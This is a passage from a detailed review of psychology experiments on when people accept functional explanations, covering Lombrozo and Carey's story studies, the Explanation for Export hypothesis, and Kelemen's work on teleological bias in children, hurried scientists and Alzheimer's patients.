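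The answer about what the lemurs wanted rules out only the crudest version of this mistake. A student can deny that lemurs *wanted* large eyes and still think that they got them because they *needed* them, or because nature was looking after them. None of the answers on the questionnaire would have revealed this. Kampourakis describes a classroom exercise that might. If animals have whatever organs they need, dolphins ought to have gills, as sharks do. A student who thinks in terms of selection can explain that dolphins inherited lungs from ancestors that lived on land, but a student who thinks in terms of needs has no explanation. Kampourakis proposed the exercise for teaching, but a researcher could put a similar question to people who have just accepted the explanation of the lemur's eyes.

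The lemur story also differs from the gopher story in ways largely unrelated to intention or how common the process is. When people ask why Fred's gophers have pointy claws, they may expect to hear Fred's reason, which is that pointy claws sell. The natural selection story has nobody whose reasons people could expect to hear instead of the function. Large eyes also help the lemurs, whereas pointy claws help gardeners, and Kelemen's adults were much readier to explain an animal's body part by a benefit to that animal. Finally, the lemur answer says the eyes are better for catching bugs, which comes close to stating why selection favoured them, while the gopher answer mentions only damage to roots. Any of these differences could have raised acceptance, and we can't tell which did by comparing the two stories, because they come from separate experiments with separate groups of people.

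Intention may matter to other people even if it doesn't matter to these students. Lombrozo and Carey point out that before Darwin people understood few processes that had a consequence etiology without a designer, and that many adults still find natural selection hard to grasp. They think most people may need education to learn to accept functional explanations that don't involve intention. Students at selective universities are the wrong people to test that idea on.

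### Does the process have to fit a pattern?

Lombrozo and Carey think people want *generality* as well as an effect that helped to bring the feature about. A process is general to the degree that it fits a pattern people recognise and expect to recur. Lombrozo and Carey took the idea from philosophers of science, including Hempel and Oppenheim, who held that an explanation should show why the thing explained was to be expected.

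Sally's caves show how this could separate the Design stories from the NICE stories. In the Design story, Sally knows that visitors like echoes. Anyone who learns that large caves echo can then see why she would enlarge them, because people usually act for reasons they know about. In the NICE story, knowing about the echo isn't enough to expect larger caves. We would also have to know that visitors choose among the caves and that Sally copies whatever is popular without asking why. Few people would assume that about a park owner without being told.

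If this is right, people should accept a functional explanation of a NICE story more often once they know that its maker regularly works this way. The fourth experiment tested this prediction with 72 people from Harvard's summer community. Half read a single NICE story, about either Fred's gophers or Carl's dogs with glowing noses. The other half read one of these stories after two similar ones about the same maker. In the gopher set, Fred first notices that gophers with a high metabolism sell best, without realising that customers with big gardens want animals that eat a lot of weeds before they are full. He then notices that gophers with large noses sell well, without realising that a large nose helps a gopher tell weeds from other plants by smell. The story about pointy claws comes last.

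Both groups answered the same question at the end, and in both cases Fred didn't know what the claws were good for. Yet 58% accepted the functional explanation after one story and 81% after three. This is the best evidence against the idea that many people accept functional explanations only when someone intended the effect. It also avoids the problem with the lemurs, because participants couldn't have grown up hearing functional explanations of Fred's gophers.

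Lombrozo and Carey checked whether reading about three useful effects in a row might have raised acceptance just by putting such effects in people's minds. They had 18 people read three Accident stories and judge the last. Three accepted the functional explanation, compared with 3 of the 12 people who had judged the same stories singly in the first experiment. So there was no sign that repetition alone raises acceptance when the effect did nothing to bring the feature about. However, the control group was small, so its true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 6% to 39%, and the comparison group came from an earlier experiment.

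The same control helps with another worry, which arises from Korman and Khemlani's *Teleological generics* (2020). They studied statements such as "cars are for driving", and argue that people connect a kind of thing with its characteristic function directly, much as they connect cars with having four wheels. They object to accounts based on causal history because young children know what eyes and hands are for without knowing how eyes and hands came about. Their theory suggests that readers might learn from three stories about weeding that Fred's gophers are *for* destroying weeds, and then explain the claws by that function. But readers should learn much the same thing about the objects in repeated Accident stories, and repeating those stories did not raise acceptance.

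The fifth experiment tested whether people's own expectations had the same influence. If generality matters, people who accept the explanation after one NICE story should be those who already find such processes normal. Each of 36 Harvard students judged the explanations for one story and then read a second story about the same maker. Those who had read about the glowing hats, for example, learned that Carl also sells introductory yoga books. Joggers buy the books for ideas about stretching. Carl doesn't know who is buying them, but he sees that they sell quickly and orders many more. Students rated from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very") how plausible this was, given what they knew from the first story.

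The 26 students who had accepted the functional explanation rated the second story's plausibility at 6.23 on average, compared with 5.50 for the 10 who had rejected it. Among the 26, those who found the functional explanation more satisfying also tended to find the second story more plausible, with a correlation of 0.40 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Satisfaction with the mechanistic and intention-based explanations wasn't clearly related to plausibility, so the result doesn't seem to come from some people giving high ratings to everything.

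### How strong is the evidence for generality?

The increase from 58% to 81% comes from small groups, with 21 acceptances out of 36 in one and 29 out of 36 in the other. Lombrozo and Carey compared them with a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts depart from what we would expect if the two extra stories made no difference. The statistic was 4.19, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. Some statisticians apply a continuity correction to small tables because the test treats whole-number counts as if they varied smoothly. The correction slightly shrinks the difference between the observed and expected counts, which lowers the statistic to 3.2 and raises the p-value to about 0.07.

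Many statisticians find this correction too cautious, and it would be silly to believe in the effect at p = 0.04 and dismiss it at 0.07. The size of the effect is more useful to look at. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 2 percentage points, in which case generality would hardly matter, to about 43, which would be more than enough to explain the whole gap between NICE and Design stories.

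Oddly, acceptance of the *mechanistic* explanation rose by just as many people, from 27 of 36 to 35 of 36. Lombrozo and Carey suggest that the repeated stories brought out the generality of every cause in them, including Fred's engineering. But people who read single NICE stories in the other experiments accepted the mechanistic explanation between 92% and 97% of the time, so the odd figure is the 75% in the group that read one story here. Lombrozo and Carey could not say why a quarter of that group rejected the answer that the animals have the feature because Fred or Carl modified them to have it, which is plainly true in both stories.

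If that group was careless or unusually reluctant to say yes, its 58% for the functional explanation might be too low and the increase overstated. Across the experiments, people who judged a NICE story before reading another one accepted the explanation 83 times out of 140, or 59%, which gives some reassurance that 58% is not too low. The 81% differs a little more clearly from this larger group's rate (p of about 0.03 with the continuity correction). But the most recent of those groups, in the fifth experiment, reached 72% after a single story, not much below 81%. People were also not randomly assigned to experiments, so the pooled comparison can't replace the randomised one.

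The fifth experiment is weaker than the fourth. Its comparison of 6.23 with 5.50 is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts a difference as evidence only if it goes in the predicted direction. Such a test is reasonable here because Lombrozo and Carey predicted the direction beforehand, but the usual two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.07. The correlation of 0.40 is significant on a two-tailed test, but with 26 people its 95% interval extends from just above zero to about 0.7. One of the checks against yes-saying could hardly have found anything, because it compared the plausibility ratings of students who accepted and rejected the mechanistic explanation, and only one of the 36 had rejected it.

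The ratings are also hard to interpret. Students who rejected the functional explanation still gave the second story 5.50 out of 7. They seem to have thought it quite likely that Carl would stock up on yoga books without knowing who was buying them, which is unsurprising, since shopkeepers follow their sales figures all the time. But if these students saw nothing strange in the process, it is doubtful that they rejected the explanation because it lacked generality. A defender of generality could reply that when the students rated the second story, they had already read one story about Carl and knew what he was like. If so, the ratings are a less useful measure of what they thought when they judged the explanation.

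Experiment 2 also offers a test of generality that Lombrozo and Carey don't discuss. Everyone in it read two NICE stories. By the second, they had just seen a maker copy a popular feature without understanding its appeal, so the process should have seemed a little more general and acceptance should have risen. Instead, it went from 56% to 50%. Several explanations could reconcile this with the fourth experiment. The two stories were about different makers, so readers couldn't learn one maker's habits from the other's story. One earlier example may be too few. Students may also have stuck to their first answer, while people in the fourth experiment judged only the last story. If the first explanation is right, generality is a much narrower idea, because people are judging whether *Fred* usually works this way rather than whether such processes are common in the world.

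### What else could the extra stories have changed?

Even if the increase in the fourth experiment is real, it may not have occurred because the process looked more general, since reading two more stories about Fred has other effects too.

Three stories give people more chances than one to follow a complicated plot. The Accident control can't rule out this explanation for the increase in acceptance, because an Accident story has no hidden connection between the effect and the feature for people to discover. After three stories, the number of people who accepted the irrelevant filler answer fell from four to one, while acceptance of all the relevant answers rose, as we would expect if people had understood the story better. But in Experiment 2, most people understood a single story well enough, and pointing out the role of the effect did not make them more likely to accept the explanation.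 Better understanding is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but it could explain some of it.

The extra stories may also change what people think of Fred. He specialises in gophers that eat weeds, and by the third story he has made them hungrier, better at finding weeds and better at destroying them. A reader could conclude that Fred intends to make good weeders, even if he doesn't know how each feature contributes, and accept the explanation because of that intention. Lombrozo and Carey could have checked this by asking what Fred was trying to do.

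A third possibility is that the functional explanation may have seemed incomplete. The full story is that pointy claws damage roots, this makes them popular, and Fred copies what is popular. "Because the pointy claws damage weed roots" gives only the first step. People often leave out steps when they explain things, but only if the listener can fill them in. If someone asks why the train is late, "because of the leaves" is enough for a person who knows that wet leaves make rails slippery. After three stories, readers know how usefulness leads to sales and sales lead to Fred's decisions, so they can fill in the missing steps and the short answer no longer seems incomplete.

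On this reading, people don't specifically require the process to be general. They just find a short explanation easier to accept when they know the pattern behind it. A longer answer could distinguish the two ideas, such as "Because pointy claws damage weed roots, which made them popular with Fred's customers." If people accepted this after one story about as often as they accept functional explanations of Design stories, generality would matter only for filling gaps in the short explanation. If half of them still rejected it, the case that people require the pattern itself would be much stronger. None of the five experiments included such an answer.

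The third and fourth experiments also do not separate generality from familiarity, because the processes that people accepted more readily were both general and familiar. Lombrozo and Carey called the extra requirement *familiarity* in their first report of this work, the 2003 conference summary. But a person may never have heard of a process that is very common in nature, or may know one shopkeeper's peculiar habits well without thinking that anyone else shares them. To separate the two properties, researchers could give one group a single NICE story with the information that most businesses in the industry work this way, and give another group several stories about a maker whose methods are unique.

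### The earlier report of the same work

The figures in the conference summary differ from those in the 2006 paper, and two of the three are higher. The summary reports acceptance of 100% for artificial selection and 83% for natural selection among 24 undergraduates who each read one selection story. It reports 91% among another 24 people, who read two similar NICE stories before judging a third, and describes this as a rise from 50%.

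These figures are not an independent replication. According to the 2006 paper's acknowledgements, Lombrozo and Carey had presented conditions from Experiments 1, 3 and 4 at that conference, so the two publications share data. The 50% also comes only from the first experiment. The later paper improved on this by randomly assigning people to read one story or three, and the increase was then 23 percentage points instead of 41.

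It is unclear how the two sets of data fit together. If 12 people read each kind of selection story in 2003, then 83% acceptance for natural selection means that two people rejected the explanation. But in the 2006 paper, only one of 18 people rejected it. The numbers would fit if one publication had switched the two kinds of selection, or if Lombrozo and Carey later replaced some participants. The discrepancy makes little difference to the argument, because acceptance was high for both kinds of selection in both reports.

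The overlap could matter more for the repeated stories. If the 36 people in the later paper include the 24 from 2003, about 22 of those 24 accepted the explanation. Since 29 of the 36 accepted it, only 7 of the 12 additional people would have done so. That is 58%, the same as the rate without any extra stories. Twelve people are too few to show that the effect had disappeared, and the mismatch in the selection stories is a reason not to rely on this calculation. But it is another sign that the true effect could be well below 23 points.

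Later work has treated generality as more settled than this. Liquin and Lombrozo, and Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo, describe it as one of two conditions that people place on functional explanations, and Kampourakis uses it to say which functional explanations biology teachers should accept. Korman and Khemlani, who defend a different theory, also describe it as a finding. In their second study, Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo found new evidence that people are less inclined to explain an animal's feature by its function when that function didn't help make the feature common. This supports Wright's causal condition but doesn't test generality. No independent laboratory appears to have published a replication of the fourth experiment, although one would need only a questionnaire and a few hundred people.

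The five experiments support the two conditions unequally. There is good evidence that most of these students required the effect to have played a causal role, and fairly good evidence that most of them did not also require a person to have intended it. The hypothesis that they required the process to be general is plausible and fits the rise in the fourth experiment, but the experiments don't distinguish it from the closest alternatives.

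If generality does matter, it would help explain why psychologists found such a sharp boundary between domains. Lombrozo and Carey point out that a well-known process produces useful features in both artifacts and living things, design in the first and natural selection in the second. A functional explanation of a handle or an eye therefore fits a pattern people already have. Among non-living natural things, effects seldom help bring about their causes, so people would tend to reject a functional explanation even in the rare case where Wright would allow one, such as Godfrey-Smith's small rock in the stream. On this view, people should refuse to say that the small rock is there because it holds up the large one, but become more willing to say so after seeing a stream full of such pairs.

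## What do people infer once they accept a functional explanation?

In the experiments, people wanted a functional explanation to meet two conditions. The effect had to help bring about the thing being explained, and the process had to fit a pattern they recognised. These conditions have no obvious connection, because an effect can help to bring something about through a process that nobody has heard of, and a familiar process can have useful effects that play no part in it. Why would people want both?

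Lombrozo and Carey proposed that both follow from what explanations are good for. On their hypothesis, *Explanation for Export*, explaining something picks out the information most likely to help people predict and change things in future, and a good explanation is one they can "export" to new cases. Godfrey-Smith suggested the name. The hypothesis covers explanations of every kind, not only functional ones.

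### From usefulness to the two conditions

The causal condition comes from the need to change things, which requires knowing their causes. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent it.

Suppose a neighbour wants Sally's caves to stay small. In the Design story, he could hang heavy curtains that deaden the echo, and Sally would lose her reason to dig. In the Accident story, she enlarges the caves by mistake, so the curtains would make no difference. The explanation "because larger caves produce audible echoes" would therefore help the neighbour in the Design story but mislead him in the Accident story.

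The generality condition is needed because everything has too many causes to mention. A forest fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a spark, but people blame the unattended campfire. Oxygen is present in every forest, burning or not, so mentioning it doesn't help anyone predict where the next fire will start. According to Lombrozo and Carey, a cause is worth citing if it varies from one situation to another, if the effect varies with it, and if it occurs often enough to be worth noticing. A campfire meets all three criteria. A meteorite could also start a fire, but meteorites are too rare to watch out for.

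A function that played a causal role could be like the campfire or like the oxygen. People can't inspect future cases to find out which, but a good cue is whether functions have driven the process before. Design easily meets this test, so knowing which effect a designer wants helps to predict what she will make. Readers of a single NICE story have no such assurance that an effect like the echo will matter again.

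The comparison with oxygen is loose. Oxygen is general, since every fire needs it, but it makes a poor explanation because it hardly ever varies. The echo seems to have the opposite problem, since it varies but the reader can't count on it to matter again. A useful explanation therefore needs a stable pattern and something that varies within it, and the experiments manipulated only the stability. If the hypothesis is right, people should also reject a function that is the same in every case they are comparing. For example, if every tool in Fred's shop kills weeds, "because it kills weeds" should be a poor answer to why one of them is pointy. That sounds plausible, but none of the five experiments tested it.

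Those experiments also can't count as tests of Explanation for Export as a whole, because Lombrozo and Carey had not expected generality to matter and worked out the hypothesis after seeing the results. They hoped it would tie together two conditions they called "somewhat unparsimonious and post hoc". It does so neatly, but since it was built to fit two findings, it needs to predict something else before it deserves much credit.

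They also remark that the hypothesis, if correct, gives a functional explanation of explanation itself. By Wright's standard, the usefulness of explanations must then have helped cause people's habit of explaining, perhaps through evolution or learning. One way this could work, suggested by the psychologist Alison Gopnik, is that the satisfaction of explaining something, like the pleasure of an orgasm, rewards people for doing something useful, in this case building theories. But asking adults which explanations they accept can't show where the habit came from.

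### Strevens's difference-makers

Michael Strevens's 2004 theory is the closest philosophical parallel that Lombrozo and Carey discuss. Strevens requires an explanation to cite *difference-makers*, causes that made a difference to whether the event happened at all. He identifies them by making the causal story as general as possible, so that it fits the largest number of physically possible systems. Leaving the colour of the campers' tent out of the story of the forest fire, for example, lets the story fit more possible fires. The forest would have burned whatever the colour, so the colour made no difference.

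Both accounts use generality to choose among causes, but they mean different things by it. Strevens counts possible systems, whether or not anyone has come across one. Lombrozo and Carey mean that people recognise the pattern. For example, Sally's way of running her park could occur in countless possible parks and still strike a reader as bizarre.

The two accounts also seem to treat oxygen differently. The forest would not have burned without it, so oxygen made a difference in the sense just defined, and something else has to explain why people leave it out. According to Explanation for Export, they leave it out because mentioning it would not help anybody predict the next fire. Relatedly, Lombrozo and Carey say that Strevens and other philosophers don't defend their requirements by pointing to what explanations do for the people who use them. Both accounts could be right, since a theory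 of which explanations are correct need not match a theory of which ones people prefer.

### Functions and what counts as a cause

If people use explanations to predict and intervene, thinking about something in terms of its function might also affect which events they call causes. *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) studied this with stories about *double prevention*, in which one event stops a second event from stopping a third. Suppose a gunman fires and a bodyguard rushes to intercept the bullet, but a bystander accidentally trips the bodyguard and the target dies. The death depended on both the gunman and the bystander, since the target would have lived if either had been absent. But only the gunman has a physical connection to the death, through the bullet. Philosophers disagree about whether the bystander is a cause, because some think dependence is enough and others require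 a physical connection.

Lombrozo expected people's answers to vary with how they explained the events. She drew on William James's contrast between Romeo and iron filings. Filings move straight towards a magnet and get stuck if a card is in the way. Romeo moves towards Juliet, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs over it. When there is a goal, the end stays fixed and the route can change, so people should care less about the physical route.

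In the first experiment, 64 students and other members of the Berkeley community each read one of two stories. In one, Alice throws a juggling ball at the "on" button of a stereo. Bob starts to pull out the power cord, which would prevent the music from playing, but Carol steps on the cord and the music starts. The other story has the same structure but is about an office order for pens. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate it was to say that each person had caused the outcome.

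When both helpers acted deliberately, people rated the double preventer (Carol, in the stereo story) about as highly as the direct cause (Alice). When both acted by accident, people rated the direct cause significantly higher. Only 16 people read each combination of deliberate and accidental actions, so this result needed support from further experiments.

Carol's intention might simply have made her more noticeable, so for the next experiment Lombrozo wrote versions in which Carol has the intention but doesn't act on it in the normal way. She decides to step on the cord, but the thought makes her so nervous that she loses her balance and lands on it. It sounds odd to say that this Carol stepped on the cord because she wanted music. Among 239 people recruited online, the double preventer's average rating was 0.35 points below the direct cause's in the normal stories and 0.86 points below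 it in the nervous ones. This supports Lombrozo's reading, but almost all of the effect came from the story about pens, where the gap grew from 0.10 to 1.08 points. In the stereo story, it grew only from 0.60 to 0.64.

The last experiment, with 192 people, replaced intentions with functions. One story was about shrimp that eat three kinds of plankton. A chemical in the first kind makes their skin reflect ultraviolet light, a chemical in the second neutralises the first chemical, and a chemical in the third blocks the second. Half of the readers also learned that reflecting this light helps the shrimp regulate their temperature, and that they evolved to eat the first and third kinds for this reason. Across this and similar stories, including some about artifacts, learning the function raised ratings of the double preventer but not of the direct cause.

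The effect was smaller than it had been for intentions, and physical connection still mattered. The stories may also have been too hard to follow, since readers got only 54% of the true-or-false questions about the individual shrimp right, and guessing would give 50%.

In her closing discussion, Lombrozo connects these findings with Explanation for Export. She suggests that people judge a cause by whether it would still lead to the effect in other circumstances. If Carol wants music and can't reach the cord, she can grab Bob's arm instead, but if she stumbles, a step to the left would have changed the outcome. A shrimp's diet falls in between, because evolution has fitted it to a purpose but the shrimp can't improvise. This would explain why intentions had a larger effect than functions.

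However, Lombrozo derived her predictions from the contrast between Romeo and the filings, and brought in exportability afterwards. She also didn't ask anyone how likely the music would have been to start if Bob had pulled harder. Without such judgments, the results are compatible with Explanation for Export but don't test it. Vasilyeva and colleagues (2018), whom Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo cite, provide more direct support. They found that people regard stable causes as better explanations, as we would expect if people want explanations that carry over to new situations.

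### New cases

According to Explanation for Export, people use explanations to carry information to new cases. If so, the explanation they favour should affect what they expect those cases to be like. Two online experiments published in 2014 examined this prediction.

In the first experiment, 252 people read about an invented plant, animal or artifact. One was the narp, a plant with speckles caused by a gene called XP2. The speckles attract butterflies, which pollinate the plant. Participants explained in a sentence why narps have a speckled pattern, and could mention the gene, the butterflies or both.

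Participants then read about two more speckled plants. Tomas have the same gene as narps, but their speckles serve as camouflage. Laks have a different gene, but their speckles attract butterflies. They judged how likely tomas and laks each were to have dense speckles if the speckles on narps were very dense.

Everyone had the same information about causes and effects, and both explanations of the narp's speckles were true, so any link between explanation and generalisation would have to come from which explanation people favoured rather than from what they knew. On a nine-point scale, people who had given a functional explanation rated the shared-function case about 0.9 points higher than those who had not, after allowing for whether the item was living or an artifact. Giving a mechanistic explanation did not reliably predict ratings of the shared-mechanism case.

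These people chose their own explanations, so those who mentioned butterflies may already have thought that functions were a better guide. The second experiment therefore assigned explanations to 484 people at random. Some read that they now knew why narps have speckles, namely to attract butterflies, and others read the same sentence with the gene as the reason. The functional version raised the average rating for shared-function cases from 5.69 to 6.07. Ratings for shared-mechanism cases were 5.67 after the mechanistic version and 5.57 after the functional one, a difference that could easily be chance.

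This experiment comes closer to testing Explanation for Export than any of the double-prevention experiments, because it varied the explanation and measured what people expected of new cases. The effect was real but small, at less than half a point out of nine. The analysis excluded 224 people, nearly a third of participants, mostly because they had skipped questions or failed an attention check.

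The lack of an effect for mechanistic explanations is more awkward, since the hypothesis is supposed to cover all explanations. One possible reason is that people take a gene to explain a feature as soon as they hear that it causes the feature, so repeating it as the explanation adds nothing. Hearing that a feature has a benefit, however, leaves open whether the benefit explains why the feature is there. The asymmetry does help to answer another worry, that participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because then both kinds of explanation should have had an effect.

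Even a larger effect would have supported only half of the hypothesis. The experiments show that an explanation can influence what people expect, but not that people accept explanations *because* they help them form expectations. Also, because narps are fictional, nobody can check whether butterflies predict dense speckles better than the gene does.

### From what is common to what ought to be

A functional explanation can also give people a standard for judging things. If zebras have stripes for camouflage, a zebra without stripes seems to lack something it should have. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo think this helps explain why people infer how animals ought to be from how they are. On their account, people notice that a feature is common, suppose that it is common because it does something useful, and then use that function to judge individual animals.

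Four studies with 591 people in total tested this. In the first, 97 people saw pictures of invented animals that differed in one feature, such as the number of spots, and learned which version was most common. When they explained why, they mentioned a function 172 times, and all but one of these functions belonged to the common version. They also agreed strongly that the animals ought to have the common feature. But those who had mentioned a function did not agree more strongly than the others, perhaps because nearly everyone already agreed about as strongly as the scale allowed.

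The second study, with 197 people, used less extreme distributions and varied the animals' history. Some participants read that the animals lived undisturbed in their natural habitat. Others read that people had bred them in captivity and that a temporary accident had made one version common. Participants mentioned functions in 78% of the explanations in the natural-habitat group and 11% in the captivity group.

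The first group also agreed more strongly that the animals ought to have the common feature, and the difference in explanations statistically accounted for part of this gap. This result is only partial evidence that the explanations caused the judgments, because participants again chose their own explanations, and people who think of functions may differ in other ways.

"Ought" is ambiguous, so Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo also asked about more specific claims. Judgments about what an animal ought to have were closest to judgments about what would be *best* for it. Few people agreed that an animal without the common feature had "done something wrong", though these ratings were slightly higher for the animals in their natural habitat.

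The third and fourth studies supplied the function directly. In the third, 97 people learned, for instance, that having many spots gave an animal better camouflage, but weren't told how common such animals were. They expected the useful version of the trait to be more common and more typical, and agreed that the animals ought to have it.

The fourth study, with 200 people, compared animals in their natural habitat with animals that had just arrived somewhere new, where a feature happened to be useful. Its usefulness there could not have helped produce the feature. People still said the newcomers ought to have it, but less strongly than for the animals in their natural habitat. They were also less inclined to see the useful version as typical of the newcomers. When they imagined the animals 100 generations later, this difference in typicality disappeared, presumably because the benefit would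 have had time to shape the population by then.

That fits Explanation for Export, since people seem to use functions to predict how a species will change. But people also expected the useful version to be about as common among the newcomers as among the animals at home, although the newcomers had not yet had time to adapt, which fits less well with careful reasoning about causes. They apparently considered history when judging what was typical but not when estimating what was common.

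The studies give good evidence that information about functions affects people's expectations and standards, and that causal history limits some of these effects. They don't test whether people accept functional explanations in order to make predictions. Explanation for Export doesn't obviously predict judgments about what ought to be, although a standard could help someone who wants to intervene, such as a breeder deciding which animals to keep. Lombrozo worked on both the 2010 and 2022 experiments, so they aren't independent support for her earlier hypothesis.

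An explanation can be easy to apply to new cases and still be wrong. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo describe someone who thinks mothers ought to be the main carers of children because natural processes produced this arrangement and make things better over time. The second assumption is false, because evolution does not guarantee improvement. Research they cite suggests that such reasoning can lead to moral blame. Lewry and colleagues (2021) found that people sometimes think humans exist to reproduce, and judge those who choose not to have children as immoral.

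## What do people do when they do not know the causal history?

Lombrozo and Carey told their participants how each thing had come about, so everyone who judged Sally's caves knew why she had dug them. Outside an experiment, people seldom know this much. Most of us couldn't say how a sand dune became grainy, but we can still judge whether it is grainy *for* something. In other cases, people once knew the history but have forgotten it, or they know it but don't think of it.

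Psychologists have studied all of these situations, mostly with functional explanations that science rejects, such as the claim that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them. They call these explanations "unwarranted".

### Children who have not learned how rocks form

The first and second graders in Kelemen's study of pointy rocks had never taken a formal course in physical science, and they mostly chose functional answers. Kelemen asked each child about four natural objects, and 11 of the 16 first graders and 12 of the 16 second graders chose the functional answer at least three times. If the children had been guessing, only about five in each grade would have done so. None of the 16 adults chose the functional answer that often.

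The children in the first study might have thought they were playing a storytelling game, so Kelemen began a second study by showing a new group, with pictures, how scientists think clouds form: the sun heats water, the vapour rises and cools into drops, and the drops collect. She then asked the children to think like scientists about the animals and rocks. First graders still chose functional answers for natural objects 68% of the time, and second graders 72%. Fourth graders chose them 44% of the time, compared with 57% in the first study, but the results of the two studies did not differ significantly.

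The science lesson makes the game an unlikely explanation, which left Kelemen with two others. When children have no better explanation, they may borrow the kind that works for spoons and cups, without otherwise thinking of rocks as being for anything. Or they may really believe that natural things were designed, in which case a river too dirty for animals to drink from would seem broken to them, like a refrigerator that no longer cools.

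Some evidence suggests that people assume design. Kelemen cites work by Evans, who found that American children aged six to eight strongly endorsed the idea that God made natural objects, whether their parents were Christian fundamentalists or not religious. Kelemen and DiYanni (2005) then asked British children why the first ever thunderstorm, bird or mountain existed, and whether someone had made it. *Is the bias for function-based explanations culturally universal?* (Schachner, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in this work, people who explained nature by purposes also tended to say that an agent such as God had caused it. The link doesn't show whether children first believe in a maker and infer a purpose, or first accept a purpose and infer a maker.

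Keil and Atran held that children restrict functional explanations to artifacts and living things from early on. This view, "selective teleology", is opposed to Kelemen's "promiscuous teleology" and has some support from children's own questions. Liquin and Lombrozo cite a study by Greif and colleagues in which young children would ask what a long tail is for but not what a kangaroo is for. This finding conflicts with Kelemen's less than it seems to, since a child who never wonders what rocks are for may still choose a purpose for them when an adult offers one.

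### Three ways to read the difference

Kelemen's results show that young children and educated adults answer differently, and there are at least three possible reasons.

- **A functional default.** People are drawn to functional explanations throughout life. Learning about causes holds this tendency in check without removing it.
- **A fixed rule.** Children and adults both require the effect to have helped bring the thing about, but they have different beliefs about what happened. If a child thinks that someone made rocks pointy to protect them, then by Wright's standard she is right to accept the functional explanation.
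- **A changing rule.** Young children accept any useful effect as an explanation, and only later come to require that it played a causal role.

The table shows what each would predict if it were the whole story.

| Person judging the explanation | Functional default | Fixed rule | Changing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child who learns that a rock became pointy by accident | Accepts it less often | Rejects it | May still accept it |
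| Adult with little schooling in science | Accepts it often | Accepts it if they believe in a suitable history | Answers like other adults |
| Scientist with three seconds to answer | Accepts it more often than usual | Answers as usual, unless the history is slow to come to mind | Answers as usual |
| Adult who has lost much of their causal knowledge | Accepts it often | Depends on what they now assume | Answers like other adults |

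The case in the top row would be the most informative, and a researcher could test it by reading Lombrozo and Carey's Accident stories to six-year-olds. None of the experiments discussed here did this. Kelemen's lesson came closest, but it explained how clouds form, and a child can learn that and still think that someone made the rocks. There is more evidence on adults.

### Adults in a hurry

If adults have learned to suppress a tendency they had as children, it should reappear when they have no time to suppress it. Kelemen and Rosset (2009) tested this by asking undergraduates to judge one-sentence explanations as good or bad, some at their own pace and others under time pressure. Some of the explanations were functional but unwarranted, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. Students accepted more of these when they had to hurry, but did not make more mistakes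 on control sentences, which included ordinary true and false explanations. Haste therefore seemed to affect functional explanations in particular.

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, gave the same kind of test to physical scientists, who reject such explanations as part of their job. The scientists also accepted more unwarranted functional explanations when they were hurried, with 3.2 seconds for each sentence. We would not expect this if people's rule for accepting functional explanations changed permanently in childhood.

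Rottman and colleagues (2017) reasoned that if the tendency to accept functional explanations is universal, it should also be detectable in China, where philosophical and religious traditions are very different from those in the West. Liquin and Lombrozo cite this work, along with Kelemen and Rosset's, as evidence that adults wrongly accept such explanations when hurried.

Liquin and Lombrozo tried to repeat the finding but got a different result. They asked 171 American adults to mark 100 sentences as true or false, of which 30 were unwarranted functional explanations and 70 were controls. One group had 4.2 seconds per sentence and the other had no time limit. Time pressure raised the odds of accepting an unwarranted explanation by about two thirds, but it also doubled the error rate on the controls, from 10% to 20%. The two effects did not differ significantly, so in this experiment time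 pressure seems to have made people worse at the task in general.

Liquin and Lombrozo recruited participants online and gave them less practice and no breaks, so these participants may have been less careful than people in a laboratory. But the earlier method also has a problem, because Kelemen, Rottman and Seston excluded anyone who got fewer than 80% of the control sentences right. This removes careless people, but it also limits how much time pressure can appear to reduce accuracy on the control sentences, which makes it easier to conclude that time pressure impairs only functional judgments.

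The test sentences may also be hard for a reason that has little to do with purpose. In "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life", both statements are true but the "because" reverses cause and effect, which a hurried reader could miss. Not all the control sentences have this problem. Adults quickly reject "animals grow ears because they need to smell things", for example, but that sentence gets the function of ears wrong. A fairer control would reverse cause and effect in a sentence without a purpose, such as "the wind blows because the trees bend".

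Even with these doubts, the experiments show that educated adults are less strict than Kelemen's figure of 11% for rocks and similar objects suggests. Liquin and Lombrozo's participants, hurried and unhurried combined, accepted 52% of the unwarranted explanations. In the 2013 experiments, members of the general public accepted 47%. Many of these sentences, such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe," sound much more sensible than the one about rocks.

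### Adults without the knowledge

Adults who answer in a hurry still have their knowledge. To see what happens without it, Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, studied Romanian Romani adults and asked whether people become more selective about functional explanations simply by growing up or by learning science. If growing up were enough, these adults should have been about as selective as American undergraduates. But according to Liquin and Lombrozo's summary of this study and a later one by Sánchez Tapia and colleagues, unwarranted functional explanations were quite common among adults without Western schooling. This suggests that age alone does not make people more selective.

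Schooling teaches more than the causes of things, though. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that a follow-up study in the 2013 work tested humanities academics, who also accepted more functional explanations under time pressure. Their overall rate was lower than that of college students but no higher than that of the physical scientists. If knowledge of physical causes is what keeps people from accepting functional explanations, the physical scientists should have accepted fewer than the humanities academics did.

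One possible reply is that the sentences needed only school-level science, so a physicist's extra knowledge made no difference. Another is that people avoid unwarranted functional explanations by habitually checking their first answer, and a long education in any subject might strengthen that habit. Liquin and Lombrozo cite work by Zemla, Steiner and Sloman that fits the second reply, since people who reason less reflectively accept more of these explanations. If the second reply is correct, Kelemen could still be right that people accept functional explanations by default, but wrong about what restrains them.

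People with Alzheimer's disease once had the causal knowledge that young children lack. Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik (2007) found that these patients were again drawn to functional explanations, for instance that water is there so that animals and plants can drink. *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?*, a Cognition and Culture blog post, discusses this finding alongside the experiments on hurried adults and suggests that what people learn about causes masks their early way of thinking without replacing it.

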